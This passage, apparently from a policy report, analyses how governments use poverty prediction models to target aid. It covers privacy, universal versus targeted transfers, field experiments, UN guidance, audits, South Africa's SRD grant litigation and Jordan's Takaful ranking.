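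The UN Chief Executives Board makes the main case for recording traits such as ethnicity, disability and migration status, which is that without such data nobody can tell whether a programme discriminates against a group. Casey Dunning, a policy analyst quoted by the news service IRIN, argued that refugees and other displaced people cannot get services unless someone identifies and counts them. Chávez Villegas and Samman add that everyone has a right to be counted.

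The argument against collecting this data is that the same records can help a hostile official find people. *Who counts in poverty research?* observes that official statistics make populations easier to govern as well as easier to see. A migrant without papers might reasonably prefer missing a payment to being listed in a government database. People who expect harm will also hide, as residents of Hanoi apparently did after a campaign of evictions, which makes the data inaccurate as well as dangerous. Guven and colleagues report that not all countries with social registries have mechanisms to protect data and privacy.

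The Sri Lankan researchers warn that phone records can still identify people after analysts remove the names, and that an operator's permission to use the records does not mean its subscribers have consented. A published map can expose a whole community if most residents of an area belong to one group. The researchers' own inputs included maps of ethnic groups and data on pregnancies and births, and they say such features need a clear justification and a check for discriminatory effects.

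Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person. For a simple count, a common version uses noise with a standard deviation of *√2/ε*, where a smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. At *ε* = 0.1, the typical error is about 14 people, which barely affects a count of 900 but makes a count of 21 almost useless. The smallest groups, which are often the easiest to identify and the most likely to go unnoticed, therefore lose the most information.

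To check for exclusion, a government usually doesn't need to record everyone's group. It can ask a sample of people about their group in a separate, voluntary survey, find out whether they received aid, and calculate each group's error rate. An independent body could hold the answers and publish only the rates, so that officials who decide on payments or enforce immigration law never see who belongs to which group. Small groups would need larger samples, which increases the cost and the number of people at risk.

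Disability is a partial exception because recording it can help the person directly. A programme may need to know about an impairment to pay a higher benefit or arrange a home visit. Recording ethnicity or migration status usually helps only indirectly, and where the state persecutes a group, even a separate survey may be too dangerous. Organisations that the group trusts could instead collect reports of people being refused aid. These reports would not provide an exclusion error rate, but they could reveal a pattern without creating a list of the group's members.

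## Targeted aid or universal aid

Better surveys and outreach reduce the number of people a programme overlooks, but officials will still make some mistakes in deciding who gets aid. A government could instead pay everyone the same sum whatever their income, which is called a universal basic income. Such programmes are rare. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) gives Alaska and Iran as examples. Free public schools are a more familiar kind of universal provision.

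### The case for covering everyone

The argument that a fairer model is the wrong remedy has three premises:

1. Predictions of poverty are never perfect, so a programme that relies on them always gives nothing to some of the poorest people.
2. Singling out the poor attaches a stigma to the benefit, so some people who qualify do not claim it.
3. A programme that benefits most voters wins more political support than one that benefits only the poor, and so gets a larger budget.

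If all three are true, a government that wants to keep the pledge should widen coverage before it refines its model.

Fleurbaey makes the second and third points. He accepts that a targeted programme is the most economical on paper because it spends nothing on people who are not poor. But he notes that take-up of minimum income schemes can be as low as 50%, compared with almost 100% for universal programmes. As evidence that universal programmes attract political support, he cites Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which is very popular in a country he describes as quite hostile to social programmes. He concludes that the most effective programmes for the worst off may be ones that give them no explicit priority, but concedes that universal programmes can fail to reach marginal groups, such as Roma and travellers.

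Klasen and Fleurbaey would reserve targeted programmes for people whom a country's development strategy fails to reach. They argue that growth that creates many jobs or raises small farmers' incomes can do much more for people left behind than such programmes can. A government could follow this advice and still use a model to find the remaining poor, so their argument does not support universal payments. But it does imply that an accurate model is weak evidence that a government is keeping its pledge to leave no one behind.

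### What a fixed budget buys

The main objection to universal aid is that a fixed budget spread over everyone gives the poor little. Suppose a district has a budget of 100,000 units and 1,000 households, 200 of them poor. Each poor household lives on 1,000 units a year, and the poverty line is 1,500. The government can pay every household, or only 200 chosen by a model with 70% recall.

| | Universal payment | Targeted payment |
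|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | 100 | 500 |
| Poor households paid | 200 | 140 |
| Poor households that get nothing | 0 | 60 |
| Total reaching the poor | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Poor households that reach the poverty line | 0 | 140 |

A government would choose the universal payment if it reads the pledge as a promise to leave nobody out, and the targeted payment if it wants to get as close as possible to ending extreme poverty.

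For a government that wants to reach the furthest behind first, the better choice depends on how strong that priority is and which households the model misses. Under absolute priority, the universal payment is better whenever the worst-off household is among the 60 missed. Under graduated priority, the targeted payment is clearly better if all the poor are equally poor. If the 60 missed households live on only 400 units, the result depends on the value of ρ in the Atkinson function. At ρ = 1, the poor's gains from the targeted payment still count about twice as much as their gains from the universal one, but at ρ = 3 they count about half as much.

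The size of the objection also depends on how common poverty is. The share of the budget that reaches the poor equals the poverty rate *p* in a universal programme and the precision *q* in a targeted one. To give the poor the same total, the universal programme needs a budget *q/p* times as large, which in the example is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 times. In Khongoni, Malawi, where *p* was about 80% and the phone model's precision was 83%, a universal programme would need only about 4% more money, and it would save the cost of screening.

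Low take-up narrows the gap. If only half of the selected households claim their 500 units and the rest goes back to the treasury, the poor receive 35,000. A universal programme would then need 1.75 times the budget to match that.

Taxes could close the gap completely. Suppose the government pays every household 350 units and collects an extra 312.5 from each of the 800 that are not poor. The net cost is still 100,000, the poor still receive 70,000 in total, and the programme misses none of them. But the tax office now has to know who is not poor. Hanna and Olken report that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to pay income tax, so their governments have no income records for most of the population. Taxes on consumption would recover some of the money, but they also fall on the poor.

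### Errors in nine African countries

*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) provides strong evidence for the first premise. It uses household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda to simulate proxy means tests, and compares the predictions with surveyed consumption. It finds that the standard test helps to filter out the non-poor but excludes many poor people, which reduces its effect on poverty.

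According to the researchers' summary for the IMF (2017), predicted consumption for the poorest fifth of households was 50–100% higher than actual consumption, so a household living on $1.00 a day would appear to live on $1.50 to $2.00. The summary reports that the test classified 80% of poor households as non-poor on average, and 40% of non-poor households as poor. The 40% figure cannot be right as worded, because the test would then select non-poor households at twice the rate of poor ones. It probably means that 40% of the households the test classified as poor were not. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* cites somewhat lower averages.

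Part of this error comes from reversion to the mean. One remedy is quantile regression, which penalises errors differently depending on their direction. The analyst chooses a number τ between 0 and 1, and each household adds the following to the total that the model minimises:

- *τ × (y − ŷ)* if the prediction *ŷ* is below true consumption *y*
- *(1 − τ) × (ŷ − y)* if the prediction is above it

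With τ = 0.2, the method penalizes overestimating a household's consumption four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. This lowers the predictions, so more households qualify, both poor and not poor. Brown and colleagues found that methods of this kind generally did better than the standard test. They also compared the test with simpler alternatives, including equal payments to everyone and payments to older people, widows or households with children, according to the slides *Targeting households and individuals* (2017).

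The World Bank has questioned how far these results apply elsewhere. *Illustrative Lessons from the Simulations Literature*, part of a 2022 World Bank book on targeting, describes most of the nine as "hard case" countries, with relatively high poverty, small programmes and weak administration. Results do vary between countries, but weak administration cannot explain errors in a simulation that uses survey data, and there would be further errors in a real programme. High poverty also strengthens the case for universal aid, because less of the money goes to people who are not poor.

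### Targeted and universal payments in Indonesia and Peru

Hanna and Olken tested the fixed-budget objection with 2010 and 2011 surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They built each country's proxy means test on half the households and tried it on the other half. The target group was roughly the poorest 33% in Indonesia and 28% in Peru. The tests explained 53% to 66% of the variation in consumption. To reach 80% of the target group, the governments would also have had to pay 22% to 31% of everyone else.

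The researchers then fixed each country's budget at about the size of an existing programme, $1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru, and varied the number of households paid. They judged the results with the Atkinson function at ρ = 3, which gives strong priority to the poor. These were the best programmes:

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population paid | 19% | 18% |
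| Share of the target group missed | 58% | 52% |
| Share of other households paid | 7% | 6% |

Both did much better than a universal payment, and the conclusion was similar at ρ = 1 and ρ = 5. Targeting cost only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru, so abolishing it would have saved little.

By this measure, the best programme gives nothing to more than half of its target group, because the larger payments to the households it reaches outweigh the harm to those it misses. Many of the missed households are probably among the least poor in the group, since the programme has fewer places than the group has members, but some will be among the poorest. A government that accepted this result could still claim to put the furthest behind first, but could hardly say it was leaving no one behind.

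Hanna and Olken acknowledge that real errors may be higher because household data go out of date. They also measured how often a programme treats similar households differently. When a programme pays 30–40% of the households outside the target group, households within five percentiles of each other in consumption are treated differently about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. A universal payment avoids this unfairness. It also makes it easier for people to know what they are owed, whereas governments keep the formulas for proxy means tests secret to discourage cheating.

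The evidence on the other two premises is weaker. Requiring people to apply does not always harm the poor. In an Indonesian trial, households had to spend about three hours applying for a benefit instead of waiting for an interviewer to visit. Recipients were about 20% poorer than under automatic screening, mainly because better-off households expected to fail the test and did not apply. A more complicated form could have the opposite effect.

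Hanna and Olken agree that political support may increase budgets when more people benefit, but neither they nor Fleurbaey estimate by how much. Medicare's popularity shows that a broad programme can win lasting support in a rich country, but not that voters in a poor country would more than triple an aid budget, as the 1,000-household example requires.

### More places or better predictions

A government with extra money for a targeted programme can improve the model or add places. Universal coverage is what it gets if it keeps adding places until nobody is left out. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two options with the prediction-access ratio:

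*ratio = increase in recall from more places ÷ increase in recall from better prediction*

The two improvements are usually the same size, for example selecting one percentage point more of the population and raising *R²* by one point. A ratio above 1 means that adding places would include more of the worst off than improving the predictions would.

Suppose a programme is looking for the poorest fifth of the population, has places for a fifth of the population, and chooses recipients using a model with an *R²* of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow a normal distribution, its recall, the share of the poorest fifth it reaches, is about 44%. Adding places for another 1% of the population raises recall by about 1.6 percentage points, roughly 2.7 times the gain of about 0.6 points from raising *R²* by 0.01.

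The main theoretical result is that the ratio is at least 1 when *R²* is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in the target group. These conditions cover most real programmes. The ratio is much larger when places are very scarce. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because better prediction is worth more when a model explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the number of places matches the target group.

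Costs can reverse the conclusion. The rule is to add places only if:

*cost of one more point of places ÷ cost of one more point of R² < ratio*

In a country of a million households, a programme that pays $200 each must spend $2 million to cover another 1% of households. If a better survey would raise *R²* by one point for $500,000, the expansion costs four times as much as the survey. That ratio is above 2.7, so the survey is the better use of the money. An extra place costs much less in an employment service that only interviews people, so the result supports expanding assessments more strongly than it supports expanding payments.

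It also weakens the case for complicated models. In the German data on jobseekers, the recall of a small decision tree that fits on one sheet was only 1–8% lower than the machine-learning model's. The employment service could make up the difference with extra places, and its staff could explain the tree's decisions.

### Surveys, phone records and neighbours in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi experiment in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* measured what each method costs and how well local people choose, both of which most accuracy studies leave out. It ran in 2023 in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, between 12 and 25 residents met and agreed on which 20% of households had the lowest socio-economic status.

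The researchers compared the methods for a programme with a $5 million budget that screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. The last column of the table shows each method's welfare gain as a share of the gain from perfect, cost-free targeting, again with ρ = 3.

| Method | Recall | Cost of screening | Payment per household | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $178,000 | $229 | 59% |
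| Phone model | 32% | $47,000 | $236 | 45% |
| Community selection | 26% | $252,000 | $226 | 39% |
| Lottery | 21% | none | $238 | 33% |

The proxy means test was the best choice here. It cost more than the phone model, but the extra cost reduced each payment by only $7.

The study did not test a universal payment, which would have been $50 per household. By this measure, it would do at least as well as the lottery. Each household would be certain to receive the amount the lottery gives it on average, and under a welfare function in which each extra dollar adds less than the last, a certain sum is worth more than a gamble with the same average. A universal payment would therefore achieve at least a third of the possible gain and leave no one out.

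The best method depends on a programme's budget per household screened. In Bangladesh, where the proxy means test cost an unusually low $1.25 per household, the phone model was better only for programmes with less than $4 per household screened. At a more typical test cost of $4, the threshold rose to $15. With data from Togo, where the phone model was more accurate, the thresholds were $31 and $51. The Togolese programme had about $24 per household, and the phone model narrowly beat the proxy means test there, with 68% of the possible gain compared with 66%. The Togolese figures leave out households without a matched phone number, which biases the comparison in favour of the phone model.

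The researchers estimate that phone models would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, but these programmes have little money for each household they screen. With a budget of $4 per household screened, a programme that pays 21% of households can give each recipient household at most $19. A government in that position might help the poor more by enlarging the budget than by changing how it selects recipients.

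### Areas, categories and communities

Some designs lie between a model that scores every household and a payment to everyone.

**Covering whole poor areas.** Suppose the district of 1,000 households has ten villages of equal size, and half of the poor live in two of them. Paying all 200 households in those two villages 500 units each would deliver 50,000 to the poor but miss 100 poor households elsewhere. Neighbours would at least get equal treatment. In the Togolese simulation, paying everyone in the poorest cantons achieved 62% of the possible gain, close to the proxy means test's 66%. The method worked badly in Cox's Bazar, where choosing the poorest areas identified only 24% of the poorest households. It depends on poor people living apart from others, which is less likely within a district than across a country.

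**Covering categories.** A programme can pay all families with young children, or everyone above a certain age. If 400 households in the district have young children and 120 of these are poor, each would get 250 units and the poor would receive 30,000 in total, less than half of what they would receive under the model. But age is easier to check than consumption, and people cannot change it to qualify. Many voters also expect to belong to the category one day, which may help explain Medicare's popularity. The main drawback is that a destitute adult outside the category gets nothing.

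Letting communities choose who receives aid worked badly in Bangladesh, and it did no better when the researchers counted only how well it found the poorest households within each neighbourhood. Private rankings by neighbours matched consumption more closely than the public meetings did, so some local knowledge may be lost in public discussion. Hanna and Olken report much better results from an earlier experiment in Indonesia, where communities were only slightly worse than a proxy means test at finding households with low consumption, and much better at finding those who considered themselves poor. The researchers found no sign that local elites took the benefits for themselves.

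Communities may also define poverty differently. The meetings in Bangladesh were more likely to choose widows and widowers than other people with the same consumption. Communities in Indonesia did something similar, apparently because they considered what people could earn. If so, low recall for consumption poverty partly reflects a disagreement about who is furthest behind.

*Who gets what?*, published by the International Food Policy Research Institute in October 2026, describes an experiment on how community leaders divide aid. Researchers randomly varied the budgets and selection rules in 180 Ethiopian communities. Leaders with smaller budgets made smaller payments but still gave most households something. Leaders with more freedom to choose were better than those bound by fixed rules at reaching poorer households and those affected by conflict. Favouritism was more common when leaders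 were allocating real money, had larger budgets and lacked that freedom.

The leaders' choices are close to the universal payment in the 1,000-household example, and the opposite of what Hanna and Olken's calculations support. The leaders may have wanted to avoid turning away people they live among, or doubted that anyone could reliably separate the poor from the slightly less poor. Either would be a reason for a national programme that leaves the choice to communities to set a minimum payment.

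**Combining universal and targeted payments.** Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, treat targeting as one element of universal social protection, in which everyone should have some protection but eligibility and benefits can differ between people. In the district, the government could spend half of the budget on paying every household 50 units and the other half on paying an extra 250 to each of the 200 households the model selects. The poor would receive 45,000 in total. Compared with targeting the whole budget, the 140 poor households the model finds would get 300 each instead of 500, and the 60 it misses would get 50 each instead of nothing.

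## Project rules, audits and court cases

People who are denied payments need a way to challenge the decision, whatever mix of targeted and universal payments a government chooses. The pledge to leave no one behind is not legally binding, so it can constrain a poverty model only through other rules. A funder can make the pledge a condition of its projects, auditors can use it to judge a programme, and courts can enforce national rights that partly overlap with it.

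### UNDP's rules for its own projects

The first principle of UNDP's social and environmental standards for its projects is to leave no one behind. In the pledge, governments promise only to "endeavour" to reach the furthest behind first, but UNDP's *Leave No One Behind*, which sets out the principle, requires the agency to give priority to the most marginalised people. It counts people as left behind if they live in extreme poverty or if disadvantages limit their choices relative to others. UNDP identifies them using the five factors from its 2018 discussion paper, which include geography and discrimination.

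The principle doesn't set a minimum share of the poorest people that a project must reach. If UNDP helped a ministry build a proxy means test, staff could easily show that the test was meant for the poor, but they couldn't use the principle to judge whether missing half of the poor was acceptable.

In a 2022 evaluation, UNDP found that 86% of its projects in 2021 "targeted" at least one group at risk of being left behind. The figure is weak evidence about who benefited, because a project can target a group without reaching it. The groups are also broad. UNDP's list of common grounds for exclusion includes sex, age and place of residence, so a project for women could qualify even if it reached only better-off women.

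The figure also counts projects, not people or money. If 86 projects cost $1 million each and another 14 cost $20 million each, the 86 would receive only 23% of the money. When a project uses a model to choose recipients, the model's errors widen the gap between the people the project aims to help and the people it reaches. The phone model in Khongoni found only 20% of the poorest tenth, but a project that used it would count as targeting the poor, the same as one that found them all.

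The evaluators found that UNDP had its best results in areas where it had worked since before the Sustainable Development Goals existed. Elsewhere, limited guidance, biased planning and fragmented programmes held it back. They recommended that UNDP make a clear plan for supporting those furthest behind and consider the principle of leaving no one behind when it allocates resources.

### What AI guidance requires

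General guidance on AI deals with models more directly, but little of it sets a standard that a model could fail.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding text that its member states adopted in 2021, calls on governments to assess the effects of AI systems, including on poverty. It also suggests that public bodies consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer.

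The *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022) apply to UN agencies, not to governments. Under them, an agency should tell people when an algorithm has influenced a decision about their benefits and give them access to the reasons. As a rule, it should not leave decisions that affect fundamental rights to an AI system. Read strictly, this would stop an agency from letting a model alone decide who gets food aid.

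The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, is mainly about cooperation between governments. It led the General Assembly to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, neither of which can approve or stop a national aid programme.

The most practical of these documents is *Exploring Fairness in Machine Learning for International Development* (2020), which researchers at MIT wrote for the US aid agency USAID. It explains several statistical definitions of fairness and leaves project teams to choose among them. The US government closed USAID in 2025, so the guide no longer has a donor's support.

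| | Names a fairness measure | Sets a threshold | Names a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | no | no | suggests an ethics officer |
| UN system principles | no | no | requires human accountability, but names no post |
| Global Digital Compact | no | no | no |
| MIT guide for USAID | explains several | no | no |

A rule with all three might require a programme to miss no more than 30% of the poorest tenth, and require the head of the agency to sign a statement that the programme meets this limit. International guidance doesn't set such a rule because the error rate a programme can achieve depends on its data, its budget and how common poverty is, so a limit that is easy to meet in one country could be impossible in another. But a funder could require each programme to set its own limit in advance and publish the result.

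### How auditors could examine a poverty model

National audit offices are independent of the ministries that run aid programmes, and many can demand documents that outsiders never see. *How do governments ensure that no one is left behind?* (2024) is a pilot framework for these offices. UN Women wrote it with the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices, because many offices had asked for more guidance on the pledge.

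The framework is for performance audits, which examine whether a policy works as well as whether the accounts are correct. It has no section specifically about algorithms, but auditors could apply its steps to a poverty model.

1. **Find out what the government has promised.** At a UN summit in 2023, 13 countries set a target for their poverty rate in 2027, and none of the targets was zero. Lesotho, for example, aimed to go from 50% to 44%. Auditors who used only such a headcount target could approve a model that ignores the very poorest.

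2. **Choose what to audit.** Auditors can examine a single programme, the government's overall process for leaving no one behind, or the way it applies the principle in planning and budgeting. An audit of a cash transfer programme could show that its model misses many poor households. To find out why, auditors might also have to examine the statistics office whose survey left those households out. The framework favours audits that cover the whole of government, which would make this easier.

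3. **Identify the people involved.** UN Women distinguishes people who can claim a right, people who have a duty to act, and people who could help but have no duty yet. With a phone-data model, a poor household may belong to the first group and the ministry to the second. The network operator and the researchers who trained the model may belong to the third. The framework also tells auditors to look for groups that others overlook. Here these would include people who never applied.

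4. **Set the scope, questions and criteria.** For a poverty model, the questions could follow the three tests from the pledge: whether the data cover everyone, whether the model misses some groups more often than others, and whether it finds the worst off. The criteria could come from the programme's own rules and from national discrimination law.

5. **Collect evidence.** Auditors should not rely only on the survey that the model's developers used, since it may leave out the same people as the model. They could interview a fresh sample. With 400 randomly chosen poor households, the margin of error for the exclusion error rate would be about 5 percentage points. They could also trace some refused applications from the form to the final decision.

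6. **Help the findings have an effect.** An audit office usually reports to parliament and cannot order a ministry to change a formula. It can, however, publish the error rate and return later to see whether it has fallen.

In the framework's reading, the pledge calls for universal social protection, among other things, so auditors could ask why a government ranks poor households at all. Many audit offices avoid questioning policy choices, and would probably examine how well the ranking works instead.

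### Automated checks for a South African grant

Courts, unlike auditors, can declare a selection rule unlawful. A South African court did this with the automated checks for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a monthly payment for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and it now pays R370 a month.

#### How the checks work

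People can apply only online. They declare that they lack the means to support themselves and answer questions about their income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then compares their details with government records, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks their bank how much money they received that month. If the total is more than R624, SASSA refuses the grant. When the two checks disagree, SASSA uses the bank's figure.

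The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", but the system applies fixed rules that officials wrote. It is not a poverty model trained on a survey, and it doesn't estimate consumption or rank people.

Fixed rules can still produce wrong decisions. In allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), two lawyers describe an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The deposits push the account over the grant's limit, and the system refuses the grant without giving the applicant a chance to explain.

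Small changes to such rules can affect millions of people. In April 2022 the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and stopped accepting applications by other means. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. After a civil society organisation went to court, the government agreed to raise the limit to R624.

#### The High Court judgment

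Two non-profit organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025, in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025). His main findings were:

- **Online-only applications are unconstitutional.** Many people who qualify have no smartphone or internet access. The government argued that they could borrow a phone from a friend or a local chief, but Twala considered this irrelevant. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices too.
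- **The database checks are invalid.** Both sides accepted that the records were unreliable because agencies did not update them regularly. Twala called it "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own databases.
- **The bank checks are invalid.** They treat every deposit as income, whatever it is for. Some applicants share an account with relatives, and others have none.
- **People who appeal must be able to submit new evidence.** The regulations prohibited this, and the government conceded that its appeal process was too narrow.
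- **The government must plan to raise the grant and the income limit.** Both had lost value to inflation, and both were below the official food poverty line.

Twala also concluded that the government was using the barriers to save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified, but budgeted for only 10.5 million. Even with perfect checks, that budget could reach at most 57% of those who qualified.

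The judge accepted some of the government's arguments. He agreed that a large programme needs safeguards against fraud, and found nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts and other support. He also declined to set the amount of the grant, which he regarded as a matter for the executive.

The findings on databases and appeals are the most secure, because the government had conceded much of the argument. The ruling on bank checks is easier to dispute. Twala struck down the checks altogether, although the applicants had asked, as an alternative, that the court suspend them until SASSA fixed specific faults, such as counting transfers within a household twice. Together with the ruling on databases, this would leave SASSA relying on what grant applicants say about themselves.

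The judgment rests on the rights to equality and social assistance in South Africa's constitution, not on the 2030 Agenda, but its wording is close to the pledge. It requires the government, when planning the new income limit, to consider the need to ensure that "no one living in poverty is excluded". If the order is upheld on appeal, a South African applicant can enforce it, but could not have gone to court with the pledge alone.

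#### The government's case

The National Treasury argued that bank account checks give the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and that without them the grant would in practice become universal. It estimated that ignoring irregular payments, such as gifts, would cost up to R60 billion a year. It also noted that the constitution requires the state to expand social assistance only "within its available resources".

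At the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury put the cost of all the changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa*. The upper figure is more than half of the roughly R250 billion the state spent on all social grants in 2024. The Treasury's lawyer argued that the High Court had interfered with the government's power to decide how to spend public money. A lawyer for SASSA said human review of 15 million people's records would cause "administrative paralysis", and that anyone the system wrongly refused could appeal.

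The organisations' lawyer replied that the organisations were asking for gradual increases, and that the Treasury had presented the maximum cost. Raising the grant by R20 in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at SASSA's offices. The government said it had set up self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes.

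The government's argument about cost is strongest against a large increase in the grant, but it does little to justify mistaken refusals. If the state can afford only 10.5 million payments, it could openly lower the income limit or choose the poorest applicants, so that people would not go without because they lack a phone or their records are outdated.

The argument about appeals is weak on the evidence so far. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two organisations told the court that database errors wrongly excluded 33% of people and that 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures. But if a third of the people who appeal qualify for the grant and only 1% of all appeals succeed, at most 3% of the qualifying appellants get it.

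#### The appeal

According to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's "complexity and seriousness". The Supreme Court of Appeal admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, as a friend of the court (an outside party that offers expertise). The Center's representatives argue in Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) that automated decisions without safeguards can discriminate against people living in poverty.

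Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The dispute has delayed a permanent income support policy. The Department of Social Development hopes to submit the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, but may have to revise it after the ruling.

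### What would apply to a learned poverty model

If the judgment stands, much of its reasoning would also apply to a South African programme that selected people with a learned model.

| High Court finding | Relevance to a learned model |
|---|---|
| People must be able to apply in person | Fully relevant, because an online form excludes people before a model can score them |
| Outdated records are an unfair basis for refusal | Relevant to any registry, survey or phone record that is out of date |
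| A deposit is not necessarily income | Partly relevant: a model could give deposits less weight, but might misread them in other ways |
| Appeals must allow new evidence | Fully relevant, because a prediction can be wrong even when all the data are right |
| The state may not plan for far fewer people than qualify | Relevant only where people have a legal right to the benefit |

The finding on budgets could have the largest effect. Most programmes that use models, like Togo's rural programme, pay only as many people as the budget allows. In South Africa, everyone who meets the conditions for the grant has a right to it, so a court can ask why the budget covers so few of them. A temporary programme where people below the cut-off are promised nothing is much harder to challenge on this ground.

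The case provides little guidance on how accurate or how equal a model's predictions must be. Twala did not compare error rates between women and men or between ethnic groups. He quoted an earlier ruling that the constitution does not hold the government to "an impossible standard of perfection". This implies that some errors are lawful, but neither ruling sets a limit.

### Jordan's poverty ranking

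Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helped finance, ranks households by estimated poverty, so it is closer to the models that researchers have studied. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the programme works and calls for the ranking to end.

The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs Takaful, first removes households that don't meet basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head. It then uses 57 indicators to estimate how poor the remaining households are, and pays the poorest between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). In 2022 the programme supported 120,000 households.

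#### What Human Rights Watch found

The researchers held 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people who had applied to Takaful. The interviews show ways the programme can go wrong, but not how often it does, because the applicants were not a random sample.

The clearest problem is that the formula counts only Jordanian citizens as household members, and Jordanian women cannot pass their citizenship to their husbands and children as men can. If a Jordanian woman has a foreign husband and three children without citizenship, the formula treats the family of five as a household of one, which can reduce its payment or exclude it. If the father were the Jordanian parent, the children would be citizens and the formula would count at least four people. The rule puts some women's families at a disadvantage, which is clear without calculating error rates.

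Another rule makes exclusion errors more likely. Applicants state their income, but the formula uses that figure only if it is higher than its own estimate:

*income used = the larger of stated income and estimated income*

If a family truthfully reports earning 250 dinars, the rule uses 250 when the formula estimates 200, but 300 when the formula estimates 300. This makes it harder to qualify by understating income, but leaves families unprotected when the estimate is too high.

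Some applicants also said they could submit the form only if their stated expenses matched their income. One father earned 250 dinars a month but spent 140 on rent and 320 on other expenses, sometimes with help from relatives abroad. He had to understate his expenses, which hid his debts and his dependence on family.

Cars and other possessions can count against a family even when the family needs them to survive. A woman in one of Jordan's poorest villages told the researchers that her family used its car to fetch water, though they could not always afford fuel. The Takaful cash transfer program paid the family in 2021 and dropped it in 2022. She blamed the car, but because the formula is secret, neither she nor the researchers could confirm this.

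#### The replies

The National Aid Fund said that applicants may report expenses up to about 20% above their income. Under that limit, the father in the example could have entered no more than 300 dinars in expenses. The agency introduced the limit because many applicants had reported high expenses and no income.

It also said that none of the 57 indicators can exclude a household by itself. But it acknowledged that owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically excludes a household. It declined to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". It also pointed out that people can apply at 68 branches and 290 registration centres as well as online.

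The World Bank described Takaful as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and as part of a broader move towards universal social protection. The Bank said it was working with the government to refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023.

Neither reply answers the objection about citizenship, because a programme can be good at getting money to the poor overall and still undercount the families of women who married foreigners.

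#### Developments since the report

Jordan has kept the ranking and expanded the programme that uses it. According to a World Bank fact sheet, monthly support from the National Aid Fund reached 220,000 households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018, and its budget rose from 100 million to 240 million dinars. This growth has probably helped many poor families whom the smaller programme missed, but it does not show whether the formula now identifies the poorest more reliably.

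In 2024 Jordan's government approved a plan to use the registry used for the ranking in five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for people with disabilities, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). The Bank presents this as a step towards universal coverage, but a single registry error could also make a family lose several kinds of help.

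### Appeals and explanations as part of fairness

Fairness tests usually compare a model's decisions before anyone appeals. What matters to a poor household is the final decision. Let *e* be the exclusion error rate before appeals, *a* the share of wrongly refused households that appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed:

*exclusion error rate after appeals = e × (1 − a × s)*

Groups that start with the same error rate can have very different rates after appeals. In this invented example, appeals are equally likely to succeed in both places, but people in the village rarely appeal because they live far from the office.

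| | Town | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion error rate before appeals | 30% | 30% |
| Share of wrongly refused households that appeal | 60% | 10% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Exclusion error rate after appeals | 16% | 28% |

The village would gain more from an official who visits and helps people appeal than from a small improvement in the model. A programme can also review some refusals without waiting for an appeal, for example in areas where few people complain.

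#### Wrong data and wrong predictions

An appeal can concern incorrect data, as when a registry lists a car that a family has sold. In Jordan, the registry supplies 80% of the information on the application form, so applicants need to be able to see and correct it. Human Rights Watch recommended a data protection law that would let people do this.

In other cases the data are all correct but the prediction is wrong. A widow may live in a solid house that her husband built years ago and have nothing to eat. Her record contains no mistake to correct, and an appeal that runs the same data through the same formula will produce the same answer. She needs to be able to present direct evidence of hardship, such as an interviewer's visit, to someone with the power to overrule the model.

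A programme also needs money for successful appeals, because it cannot pay a household that wins if every place has already gone to someone else. A programme with 10,000 places that expects 500 successful appeals could keep 500 places free at the start. This lowers recall at first, but some places then go to people who can show that the model missed them.

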